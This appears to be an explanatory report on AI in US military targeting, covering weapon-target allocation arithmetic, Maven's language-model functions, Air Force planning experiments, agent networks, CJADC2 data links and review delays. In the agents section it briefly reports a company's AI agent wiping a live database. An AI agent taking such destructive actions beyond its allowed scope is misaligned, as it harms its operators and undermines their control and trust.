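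Suppose there are two targets, worth 10 and 6. Weapon A has an 80% chance of destroying the first and a 50% chance of destroying the second. Weapon B's chances are 70% and 20%. If A goes to the second target and B to the first, the expected surviving value is 10 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.5, which is 6.0. The table compares all four plans, first with these values and then with the first target worth 20.

| Plan | Surviving value if the first target is worth 10 | Surviving value if it is worth 20 |
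|---|---|---|
| A to the first, B to the second | 6.8 | 8.8 |
| A to the second, B to the first | **6.0** | 9.0 |
| Both to the first | 6.6 | **7.2** |
| Both to the second | 12.4 | 22.4 |

The best plan sends the better weapon, A, to the less valuable target, because B is nearly as good as A against the more valuable target and almost useless against the other. An officer in a hurry might send A to the more valuable target instead, for a result of 6.8. Software helps because the right answer is not obvious even with two weapons.

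When the first target's value rises to 20, the best plan sends both weapons there and leaves the second target alone. Only that value has changed, while the weapons, the targets and the chances of success are the same. A person enters these values, and no sensor can supply them, because they represent how much the commander wants each target destroyed.

The formula does not include civilians. If the first target stands beside a clinic and B is a large bomb, planners might add a penalty of 2 for using B there. The original plan's total would then rise from 6.0 to 8.0, and the best plan would become A to the first target and B to the second, at 6.8. With a penalty of 0.5, the original plan would still be best, at 6.5. Planners can also forbid using B on the first target. Either way, somebody has to put the clinic into the calculation and decide how much it matters.

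The formula also treats every target as real. Suppose the first target is a yellow box with only a 15% chance of being a launcher, like the flags in the earlier example. Planners cut its value from 10 to 1.5, but the best plan still sends B there because B would achieve even less against the second target. The formula counts no loss if B destroys an ordinary lorry and kills the driver.

The basic version leaves out the cost of weapons and requires every weapon to be assigned to a target, so none can be saved for later. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) sets out versions that include the cost of each shot. With the original values of 10 and 6 and a cost of 2.5 per weapon fired, the best plan is to fire only A, at the first target.

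Multiplying the chances assumes that the weapons succeed or fail independently. By that calculation, two weapons leave the first target a 6% chance of survival. But if both crews receive the same wrong coordinates, both will probably miss the target and may hit something else.

Two weapons can be assigned to two targets in four ways, but ten weapons can be assigned to ten targets in ten billion ways. *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014) recounts Lloyd and Witsenhausen's proof that this assignment problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method quickly finds the best plan in every large case. Programs often return a good plan without a proof that it is the best. An officer cannot check the arithmetic behind a long ranking by eye, but can question the values and probabilities used in it if the screen shows them.

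### What language models do in Maven

The workflow so far does not require a language model, which learns from very large amounts of text and can answer questions, summarise and write. In November 2024 Palantir announced a partnership to bring Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, onto classified networks. Claude then powered Maven's language functions, according to CSIS. In 2026 the Pentagon told its suppliers to remove Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses.

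Reading documents is the best documented function. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), which draws on former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, reports that Claude quickly scans and summarises relevant documents. CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documentation that lists several language tools. Maven Threads lets users analyse documents they upload. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can access an organisation's own information, and Maven Logic lets staff build functions around a language model without writing code. Another tool includes a library of the rules on sharing intelligence with allies. The documentation shows that these tools exist, but not how often staff use them or how often the tools are wrong.

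A language model lets people who cannot write database queries search large databases by asking questions in plain language. An analyst might ask for every warehouse that long covered lorries left this week. The model turns the question into a search and writes an answer from the results. If it searches the wrong dates, the list will be incomplete but may look complete. Omissions are also hard to spot in summaries. An analyst can catch an invented fact by opening the report it supposedly came from, but would have to read all 40 reports to notice that a summary of them had left out the one about a clinic.

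Sean Batir, who was chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency until 2025, told Manson that language models can also absorb thousands of detections from computer-vision models and identify patterns over time. A model might notice that lorries leave the same warehouse every third night. If the vision model keeps mistaking pipes for launchers, the pattern will be real but the explanation for it will be wrong. Batir added that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action.

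Public evidence on planning with language models comes mostly from company demonstrations. In a 2023 Palantir video, an analyst asks an assistant about battlefield conditions, receives proposed courses of action and moves parts of the plan forward in the same window. CSIS notes that the video showed planned functions. In a March 2026 blog post, Palantir described feeding drone detections to an AI assistant that recommended next steps. NDTV, summarising a report in Wired, describes another demonstration in which the software alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity and the analyst asks a chatbot for help. These demonstrations are sales material, and none documents a real strike.

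Published accounts differ on how far the military has gone in using language models for targeting. Klare writes that commanders can use Maven with Claude to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, Klare adds, the system can review damage reports and produce new lists within minutes. Albergotti also says that Maven can suggest targets and help rank ways to hit them, but describes planning operations and making targeting decisions as possible future roles for language models. Both accounts may be correct, because Klare describes the combined system, and Maven's other software might do the ranking while Claude handles the documents and the user's questions. Neither account shows which component produced a given list, so an outsider cannot tell whether a language model has influenced the choice of what to strike.

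### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has published figures on how well software drafts plans, though it does not name Maven. In 2025 it ran three experiments in Las Vegas called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Companies wrote new tools in a week or two, and air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, tried them in simulated combat. The Air Force has kept the companies anonymous, and most of the results come from its own public affairs office.

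In the April experiment, battle managers had to decide which actions, from attack to rescue, were possible, permissible and desirable in response to something on the battlefield. They first worked through a scenario unaided, then a similar one with the new tools. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that average decision time fell to a seventh and the software produced three times as many valid solutions. Because everyone worked unaided first, practice may explain some of the improvement. An Air Force colonel said that machine errors were "on par with human error". If that refers to the error rate, three times as many valid solutions would also mean about three times as many wrong ones.

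In July the task was to match weapons to targets, as in the example with A and B. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* describes tools that showed battle managers a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons. Battle managers weigh variables such as weather and the risk to civilians, but the article does not say how each tool handled them. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Nobody can review 300 options during a fight, so the order of the list largely determines which ones people consider.

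The AI was about as accurate as people, according to Henley in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. One company's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, which means 90 of every 300 options would not work. The Air Force said a single correction to the algorithm would have raised the rate above 90%.

Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme and has no connection with the AI model, was more cautious. He said people had produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software ten in roughly eight seconds, but some of the software's plans were not fully viable. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. An expert has to look closely to find such errors, which uses up some of the time saved. The War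 Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts the general's remarks with the enthusiasm of the press release a few days earlier.

The speed figures also measure different things. Breaking Defense calculated from the general's numbers that the software was 400 times faster, measured in plans per second. The Air Force told DefenseScoop that recommendations came 16 times faster. For an officer who needs one sound plan, the time until someone has checked it matters more than either figure.

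In the third experiment, in September, teams from the United States, Canada and Britain had to draft complete courses of action, some of them involving space, cyber or naval forces. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. Software was up to 90% faster, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable.

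Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) why the comparison favoured the software. The organisers had deliberately given participants problems outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone, including the tools' developers, received about 20 pages of material beforehand, including spreadsheets of each weapon's chance of defeating a given target. Unlike the best software, people forgot some of this under pressure. The company behind the 97% tool had also cleaned up all the data and rewritten the narrative documents in a form the software could process.

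The published comparison therefore sets the best of several tools, working on prepared data, against people working on unfamiliar problems. Neither account gives the other tools' scores or the number of plans behind the percentages. The organisers also had people add weather events by hand because the simulation could not fully include them, even though the software had handled weather badly in July. The result is still good evidence that software can search a large body of clean, unfamiliar data better than a tired crew, but it is weaker evidence about a real headquarters, where staff know their own forces well and the probabilities in the spreadsheet may be guesses.

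Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that drafting courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at first, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

In May 2026 the Air Force joined three tools written by different companies. One identified objects, the second matched forces to them and the third generated courses of action. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the tools. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, a battle manager said that one tasking had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tools it completed five or six. The Air Force was still analysing the data. Joining tools also compounds their errors. If each of the three were right 90% of the time, with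 independent errors and nobody correcting them in between, all three would be right only 73% of the time.

A later experiment used the same approach with a crew led by a Space Force officer and a scenario in which the rules of engagement changed during the fight. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the Air Force intends to move successful tools to classified networks, and that future experiments will pose ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Those experiments will be harder to score because experts may disagree about which plans are valid.

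### Agents for battle management

The Pentagon is already moving beyond tools that answer a request and adopting agents, AI programs that carry out a task in several steps, such as running searches and operating other software. On 25 June 2026 it launched Agent Network with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, are among the main contractors.

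In the Maven demonstrations, a user starts the process by selecting a detection and asking for options. With Agent Network, an agent could start it by noticing the lorry, looking up its earlier movements, finding an armed drone nearby and presenting a finished proposal. The department says that the network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. But the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which runs the project, describes its scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The two statements are consistent if agents prepare and pass on orders that people have approved. Neither makes clear how much of the proposal a commander would examine before approving it.

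The Army is testing a narrower planning tool called COA-GPT, an experimental system that drafts courses of action. The Army's research laboratory took it to a large exercise in California in July 2026. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes the goal as cutting planning time from hours or days to seconds.

Some objections to agents concern their ability. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP. Sikka argued in 2025 that a language model must fail at sufficiently complex tasks because it can do only a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces. This objection is weak against an agent that can hand a calculation to other software. To assign weapons,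 for example, the agent could run an ordinary optimisation program instead of working out the answer in text.

Supervising agents is a harder problem. Illia Pashkov, the founder of an AI company, told Defense One that agents can compress weeks of analysts' work into an afternoon, but he also described a company whose agent had wiped a live database. A defence intelligence security official outside the programme welcomed the chance for staff to build their own agents, but said that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge and, according to Defense One, believes that governing them all will be nearly impossible. The department has promised rigorous testing and oversight of Agent Network, but its announcement included no test results.

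## Connecting sensors, headquarters and weapons

Maven users depend on data links to bring drone video to the headquarters and to send orders to a crew that can carry them out. A battle network uses such links to connect sensors, headquarters and weapons, so that information from any sensor can reach any suitable weapon. US forces already own most of the parts of such a network, but the services bought them at different times from different companies, and many exchange data badly or not at all.

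### The path of one message

The simplest arrangement pairs one sensor with one weapon. An army might connect a single artillery battery to a radar that tracks incoming shells. The radar calculates where the shells came from and sends the position in a format the battery's computer can read. The pairing is fast and easy to test, and it needs few people. But if the battery has run out of ammunition, the radar's information is wasted, even when another unit's rockets could reach the enemy guns.

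In a network, the unit that finds a target need not know who will fire at it. Stars and Stripes (2025) gives the example of Navy ships or Air Force jets that detect a target and send the data for analysis, after which ground forces strike. Suppose that a jet finds the lorry with the long covered load, and that the best-placed weapon belongs to an Army rocket battery. The message might travel like this:

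1. The jet's software creates a track, a short record of the lorry's position, speed, probable type and time of observation. It sends the track over Link 16, an encrypted radio network that US and allied aircraft and ships share.
2. A gateway, which is a computer that translates between formats, rewrites the track for the headquarters' software. If the new format has no field for the uncertainty of the position, that information disappears here.
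3. If the two networks have different secrecy levels, a filter removes anything the receiving network may not hold, such as details of the jet's radar.
4. The headquarters' software puts the track on the map and tries to match it with existing records. Staff identify the lorry, make the legal and civilian-harm checks and compare weapons, and an officer approves the strike.
5. Another gateway turns the order into a fire mission that the Army's artillery software accepts. The battery confirms that it can fire.
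6. The jet or a drone observes the result and reports it by the same route.

Delay matters at every step. At 60 kilometres an hour, the lorry travels 500 metres in 30 seconds, so a position without a time attached is nearly useless. The jet must keep sending updates, and the battery may have to wait until the lorry parks.

A network also needs fewer translators if everyone agrees on a common format. With 20 kinds of sensor and 20 kinds of weapon, engineers would need 400 translators to connect every sensor directly to every weapon. If each system translates only to or from the common format, 40 are enough. The difficulty is getting 40 programme offices and their contractors to agree on the format and keep to it.

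### Formats, secrecy and jamming

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Defense Command and Control* (2025) that operations centres still relied largely on "swivel chair" work, in which analysts read data on one system and type it into another. Each service had written its own requirements, and contractors had used proprietary designs. Many systems had non-standard interfaces, the access points through which one program requests data from another. Full command and control of a contested battlefield would require linking hundreds of critical systems.

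Classification rules can block data sharing even when the formats match. Command data often shows where forces currently are, so officials classify it highly, and each classification level may have its own network. The military departments can decide how to classify their data, but this doesn't authorize them to move it between levels. Officials told GAO that this contributes to some of the longest delays.

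Sharing data with allies adds another set of rules. American officials can mark information as closed to all foreigners, and the label is hard to remove even when sharing would serve US interests. Officials described a secret database that is critical to the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, but that Australia and Britain cannot see because it has this label. The United States also cannot put Australia and Japan on the same network unless they have a data-sharing agreement with each other, even if each has one with the United States.

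According to CSIS, Maven includes a portal that processes requests to share intelligence and automatically sends partners whatever the rules allow. But where Australia and Japan lack a sharing agreement, software cannot substitute for one.

An enemy can also jam the links by overwhelming their signals with radio noise. Jamming often slows a link instead of cutting it, which delays video far more than text. Suppose a link normally carries video at 4 million bits per second and jamming reduces it to 10,000. A track of 1,000 bits still arrives in a tenth of a second, but one minute of video takes more than six and a half hours.

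One solution is to run the vision model on or near the drone and send only the detections. The headquarters then receives a label and a position but no picture to check them against, which weakens human review when the fighting is hardest. A compromise is to send a small image cropped around the detection, which at 100,000 bits would take ten seconds over a link carrying 10,000 bits per second.

The Pentagon is preparing for poor links in other ways. A senior official told Harper that it wants to put containers of computing equipment near the front. It has asked for $60 million for a "virtual joint operations center", a command post that users with weak connections can open in a web browser. Commanders can also issue orders that state the aim and leave the method to the unit, so that the unit can keep operating if it loses contact.

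### CJADC2 and the Joint Fires Network

The United States calls the overall aim Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2. "Joint" refers to the services working together, "all-domain" to land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, and "combined" to allies. The Department of Defense set out the goals in 2019 and added allies in 2023. Many programmes are supposed to produce this capability together.

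The original slogan was to connect "every sensor to every shooter". A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard this goal as unrealistic and unhelpful. A mortar crew has little use for a submarine's sonar data, and every extra connection costs money and needs protection. In October 2024 the department issued a more practical list of 12 functions, including tracking targets continuously, generating courses of action, managing who has authority to act, and sharing data with allies.

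The Maven Smart System supplies much of the software for this work. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* lists Maven as the way to provide AI-enabled decision-making systems for CJADC2. In the lorry example, staff would use Maven mainly at the fourth step, when they examine the track and choose a weapon. Maven depends on radios, gateways and artillery software that other programmes supply.

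The Joint Fires Network works at a higher level. It gives senior commanders in a theatre, such as the Pacific, a common picture of targets and helps them divide weapons among the services and partner forces. In a large naval war, the Air Force and the Navy might each plan to fire scarce long-range missiles at the same ship while nobody fires at the one behind it. A commander who can see both plans can correct this.

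According to HigherGov's *Joint Fires Network (JFN)*, a summary of budget documents, the network operates in the security domain for special access programmes, which have stricter limits on access than ordinary secret material. That probably lets planners include sensors and weapons whose details most Maven users are not allowed to see, but it also makes the network harder to connect to others. The entry also covers the architecture that carries the data between headquarters and units, which is being developed by the Defense Information Systems Agency, the operator of military networks. The plan for fiscal 2026 was to turn the prototype into a formal programme, open its first operations centre at US Indo-Pacific Command and improve data sharing with CJADC2 in both directions.

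GAO's main criticism in April 2025 was that nobody could tell whether such projects together amounted to CJADC2. Briefings between 2020 and 2024 had variously described CJADC2 as a "warfighting function", an ability to connect sensors, and the "art and science of decision-making". The department had no framework for deciding which investments were part of it or for measuring progress, and several combatant commands could not explain how their work fitted into it. Central Command and European Command, for example, each had a separate system for sharing data with allies.

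GAO also found that units did not share the lessons of successful experiments widely, and that officials knew of nobody working on several of the most serious obstacles, including classification. CJADC2's leaders said those obstacles were beyond their authority. GAO warned that the result would probably arrive much more slowly, "if at all". It recommended a framework, a way to share lessons, and a plan for the obstacles. The department partly accepted the first, saying that an existing review process could do the job once it matured, and accepted the other two. GAO lists all three as open.

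The Army has two network projects of its own, one near-term and one long-term. In August, GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) called for better information on their schedule and cost.

### The 2026 funding decision

On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a programme of record, with its own line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan. In his memo, he called AI-enabled decision-making "the cornerstone" of the strategy for CJADC2 and moved responsibility for the platform from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Chief Digital and AI Office. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* reports that he also ordered a plan to speed up CJADC2, including an assessment of whether one manager should oversee the whole effort. Appointing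 one would address part of GAO's criticism by making someone accountable for the result.

The deadline was 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. On 22 September, Harper still described the transition as something the memo had directed. The department does not appear to have publicly confirmed that the transition finished on time.

The fiscal 2027 budget request included $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network together, according to CSIS. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027 to move beyond ‘fragmented’* (2026) reports that the department asked for more than $2 billion for a programme called Mission Command Applications, including more than $1.5 billion to expand access to Maven. The department had planned to spend about $240 million on the whole programme in 2026 and $103 million in 2025. It intends to ask for more than $1.9 billion in each year from 2028 to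 2031.

These are requests, and Congress decides how much to provide. Palantir would not receive all of the money, because the programme also pays for cloud computing, engineering and other companies' applications. Still, the requested one-year increase for Maven is larger than the nearly $1.3 billion ceiling that the department set in 2025 for Palantir's contract through 2029.

The number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. A Pentagon official linked the growth to the war with Iran and to commands' eagerness to join once they had seen the platform. Every combatant command was already using it by March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The figures don't show how many of these users work on targets.

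About 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before an August training summit, and the Marine Corps had replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that a licence starting on 1 October opened the platform to every Marine command, including the reserves, on any network they may use. The previous licence covered only named units on the department's secret network. Wider access puts more reports in one place but also increases the number of people who can enter incorrect ones.

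### Networks in Ukraine, NATO and China

Other forces divide the same work differently.

| System | Main function | Main users |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | Merges data on a map and carries targets from detection to a strike order | US commands and services |
| Joint Fires Network | Divides targets and weapons among services across a theatre | Senior US commanders |
| Delta | Shares a map of the battlefield, with reports and drone video | Ukrainian headquarters and front-line units |
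| GIS Arta | Matches reported targets with available guns | Ukrainian artillery |
| Kropyva | Provides maps and firing calculations on a tablet | Ukrainian combat units |
| MSS NATO | Provides a version of Maven for the alliance | NATO's operational headquarters |

Volunteers and soldiers began developing several of Ukraine's tools after Russia's first invasion in 2014, using ordinary tablets and laptops. A drone crew can report a vehicle on Delta, and an artillery unit can use a separate program to choose a gun and calculate its aim. Separate tools are easier to replace when one fails, but soldiers may have to copy coordinates between them, which is a smaller version of the swivel-chair problem. Ukraine also had an advantage over the Pentagon because its forces were fighting one enemy on their own territory and had urgent reasons to accept tools that were merely good enough.

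NATO bought a finished platform in March 2025, about six months after defining what it needed. The platform, NATO's version of Maven, is for Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs the alliance's operations. A common product removes many differences in format, but each member still decides which intelligence to put into it, so two officers using the same software may see different maps.

Chinese military writing presents future war as a contest between whole systems of sensors, command posts and weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper stated that "intelligent" warfare, meaning warfare that relies on AI, was on the horizon. The Pentagon's reports on the Chinese military describe multi-domain precision warfare, in which a network uses AI and large amounts of data to find weak points in an enemy's system and direct joint strikes at them. Its aim resembles that of CJADC2, with more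 emphasis on breaking the opponent's network. These statements of doctrine are weak evidence of what Chinese units can do today.

Chinese officers are also studying Maven. *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* ("The US military uses the Maven system to drive its intelligent transformation"), published in October 2026 in the armed forces' newspaper, 中国军网, credits the platform with breaking down barriers between the services' data. It also says that jamming, city buildings and deception make recognition less accurate, that stored secrets are concentrated in one place, that commanders may receive more information than they can absorb, and that allies' data laws make cross-border links fragile. The article gives no test data, and the Chinese military has an obvious interest in finding faults. But American auditors and officials have described most of the same weaknesses, and the list shows where an opponent might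 attack.

### The case for and against one platform

The best argument for a central platform is that people make better plans when they can see what other departments know. In one Pentagon experiment, engineers connected two large systems so that planners could check a course of action against available supplies. Before that, planners gathered information separately from operations and logistics staff and combined it in documents and slides. Afterwards, they could see at once if a plan would run short of fuel, for example, and change it. Transferring less information by hand also reduces typing errors.

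A shared picture can spread a wrong label as efficiently as a correct one, as with the building marked as a headquarters. Separate systems offer some protection, since a second team that keeps its own records may notice the discrepancy. But this protection is accidental, and it fails if nobody compares the records.

Dependence on one supplier is harder to solve with software design. Officials from several organisations told GAO they feared becoming locked into a contractor's AI software because changing it later would cost too much. Terrill describes Maven as government-owned, but the department pays for licences, and Palantir states in its documentation that its platform powers the system. The government could therefore own its data but struggle to move them to another system. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that making Maven the main command platform would lock the department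 in "for a decade".

After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that the department had relied on a single AI vendor and could not easily start using other models, because connecting them to classified systems takes a lot of work. The new budget includes money for other companies to build applications on Maven, which gives users more applications to choose from but also another reason to stay on Palantir's platform.

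Emelia Probasco, who traced Maven's early development in her research on the 18th Airborne Corps, told DefenseScoop that the platform had grown so quickly because it had "very little structure". She worried that making it a permanent programme could stifle further innovation, though she accepted that the change would push the services to organise training and maintenance.

A central platform is also an attractive target. Ukraine decided in 2023 to host parts of Delta in the cloud outside the country, beyond the reach of most Russian missiles, but this does not protect against stolen passwords or infected computers. In December 2022, Ukraine's cyber emergency team warned that attackers were sending Delta users fake requests to update security certificates, with malware attached.

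The Pentagon can reduce this risk by leaving data where it is. Its officials told GAO that they no longer planned to build a single repository and would instead connect existing stores. An attack that destroyed one store would then leave the others intact, although the software connecting them would still be worth attacking.

A backup matters because a network that relies on one platform can be less dependable than the fixed pairings it replaces. Suppose that each of three rocket batteries is ready to fire 70% of the time, independently of the others. A radar paired with one battery can get a response 70% of the time, while a network that can call on any of the three raises this to 97%. If every order must pass through a platform that works 90% of the time, the figure drops to 88%. If attacks leave the platform working only half the time, it drops to 49%, which is worse than the fixed pairing.

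If the radar can fall back on its own battery whenever the platform fails, a response is possible 84% of the time even under such attacks. The network and the fixed pairing therefore work best together. This requires units to maintain the old link and train with it, even in years when the platform works well.

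## Decision speed and the time left for judgment

US forces were shortening the targeting chain long before they had AI. According to *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military 'kill chains'* (Jones and Kinsella, 2026), it could take weeks or months in the Second World War to photograph a target and complete the file on it. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and drove off, and a launcher could be miles away by the time American radar had located it. Armed drones removed much of this delay from 2002, because the aircraft that filmed a target could also fire at it. AI mostly speeds up the staff work between filming a target and firing at it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI tools can turn processes that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds".

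Critics warn of "decision compression", in which the time between a proposal and a strike becomes too short for people to judge the proposal properly. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights organisations and research institutes. Whether the witnesses are right depends on which steps get faster and how staff use the time saved.

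### The steps that software shortens

Software speeds up searching images, gathering records, copying data between systems and drafting strike options. The table gives invented but plausible times for the lorry with the long covered load.

| Work | Minutes before | Minutes with software |
|---|---|---|
| Searching video and images | 50 | 2 |
| Gathering other records | 30 | 1 |
| Copying data between systems | 10 | 1 |
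| Drafting strike options | 10 | 1 |
| Verification, legal review and judgment | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 120 | 25 |

The process is almost five times as fast, but checking the lorry takes as long as before. Staff who want to see it from another side need a drone to fly there, and they may have to wait until it stops to find out who is inside. Software can help a lawyer by measuring the distance to the nearest clinic, but the lawyer still has to consider whether the evidence is good enough, and the commander still has to consider whether the expected harm is acceptable.

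The checks took a sixth of the time before and take four-fifths of it afterwards, or 20 of the 25 minutes. If a commander then wanted a decision in 15 minutes, staff would have to cut five minutes from the checks even if the software became instantaneous. As the software gets faster, more of any further saving has to come from the time people spend reviewing its work.

### The Scarlet Dragon exercises

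The most quoted evidence of how much work AI saves comes from Scarlet Dragon, the exercise series in which the 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System. The exercises start with simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco reports that the corps used about 20 staff to match the performance of the cell widely considered the most efficient in US military history, which handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war with the support of more than 2,000 staff.

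The comparison concerns the number of staff, and Probasco gives no times or error rates for either cell. The 2003 cell also worked in a war, with an enemy trying to hide and civilians near the targets. Satellites, networks and computers improved in the 20 years between the two, so AI cannot account for the whole difference. The 20 people also did not do all the work, since at least 21 software and AI companies helped develop the system and some of their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises. Probasco's team relied mainly on interviews with people who had built, used or managed the system, and watched one development exercise in June 2023.

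Some later accounts have overstated the result. Jones and Kinsella write that AI reduced a team of 2,000 to 20, but the two figures come from different organisations two decades apart. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Probasco for a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but the hundredfold difference Probasco reports is in the number of people.

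Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the work at the corps, has since given a more modest ratio. According to Hvylya's *Palantir's Maven System Plans Iraq-Scale Operations With a Fraction of the Staff*, which summarises an Economist article, he said Maven let staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the manpower. Planning a campaign and running a cell for urgent targets are different tasks, so both ratios could be right.

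Even the smaller ratio is a large saving, which a commander could use to assign more people to checking. The Army's stated goal is more demanding. According to Probasco, its leaders hope units will make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting targets both chosen and dismissed. If the same 20 people made them, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. The exercises continued in December 2025, when participants at Fort Bragg tested drones and shared targeting data through Maven, according to the Department of War's *Scarlet Dragon Links Military, Industry to Test Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*.

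### Strike rates in the war with Iran

The war with Iran provides real strike figures, although they are easy to misread. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds, according to the Department of War's *Hegseth Says 'Epic Fury' Goals in Iran Are 'Laser-Focused'* (2026). After 38 days the total was more than 13,000, an average of about one every 4.2 minutes, according to the department's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026).

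Each review can take longer than these rates suggest, because several targets can be under review at once. A rate of 1,000 targets a day means one every 86 seconds, but twenty reviewers working in parallel around the clock would have 29 person-minutes for each. That figure is generous in some respects, because it assumes that all twenty posts are always staffed and that reviewers spend no time on proposals they reject. If they rejected half of all proposals, each proposal would get about 14 person-minutes, which an analyst, a targeting officer and a lawyer might have to share.

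Many targets also had far longer reviews than the first day's rate suggests. Caine said the operation followed "months, and in some cases, years, of deliberate planning", and that the opening salvos hit hundreds of preplanned targets. Staff could have vetted those targets long before the war. But the facts can change after an early review, so someone has to check the target again before the strike.

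The pace dropped after the first day. US Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives a total of about 6,000 targets struck in the first 13 days, and a later CENTCOM sheet gives more than 11,000 by 28 March, the 29th day. These rounded totals imply that US forces struck roughly 420 targets a day from day 2 to day 13, 310 a day until day 29, and 220 a day after that. The pace could have dropped because they used up a prepared list first, or because they were running out of targets or munitions.

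Review time was probably shortest for the 4,000 dynamic targets in Caine's total, which averaged one every 14 minutes. If they had arrived evenly, 20 reviewers would have had more than four person-hours for each. But when a launcher will drive away in ten minutes, the review has to finish before then, however many staff are checking different things at the same time.

AI's contribution to the pace is also uncertain. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System. The Verge reports that it was nearly twice as large as the "shock and awe" attack on Iraq in 2003. If US forces could strike more than 500 targets in 2003, the tenfold figure cannot refer to strikes alone and probably refers to how many targets staff could process. Even the doubling may not be due to software, since the number of strikes also depends on the number of aircraft and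 missiles.

According to Manson's figures, cited in GZERO Media (2026), Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 with them. US forces struck an average of 342 targets a day in Iran. If those figures are right, the software could prepare about 15 times as many targets as forces struck, so something other than processing capacity limited the number of strikes. At 5,000 targets a day, 20 reviewers on duty around the clock would have less than six minutes of one reviewer's time for each target.

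### Review capacity and delay

Average minutes per target leave out the delay that builds up when proposals arrive at irregular times. A reviewer may have nothing to do for half an hour and then receive four proposals at once. The simplest formula in queueing theory gives the average time from a proposal's arrival to the end of its review:

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

Here μ is the number of reviews one person can finish per hour, and λ is the number of proposals that arrive per hour. The formula assumes a single reviewer who takes proposals in order, random arrivals, and review times that follow a particular distribution. If a review takes ten minutes on average, μ is 6.

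| Proposals per hour | Average time to a decision | Part spent waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 5 | 1 hour | 50 minutes |
| 5.5 | 2 hours | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| 5.9 | 10 hours | 9 hours 50 minutes |

Increasing the rate from 5 proposals an hour to 5.9, or 18%, makes the delay ten times as long. At 6 or more, the queue keeps growing. The 29 person-minutes in the Iran example are therefore an upper limit that no headquarters could sustain, since all 20 reviewers would be busy every minute and could never clear a backlog.

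A ten-hour delay may be harmless if the target is a factory, but a lorry that stays within reach for only two hours will be out of reach before the delay ends. Under the same assumptions, 14% of proposals take longer than two hours when five arrive each hour, and 82% do when 5.9 arrive.

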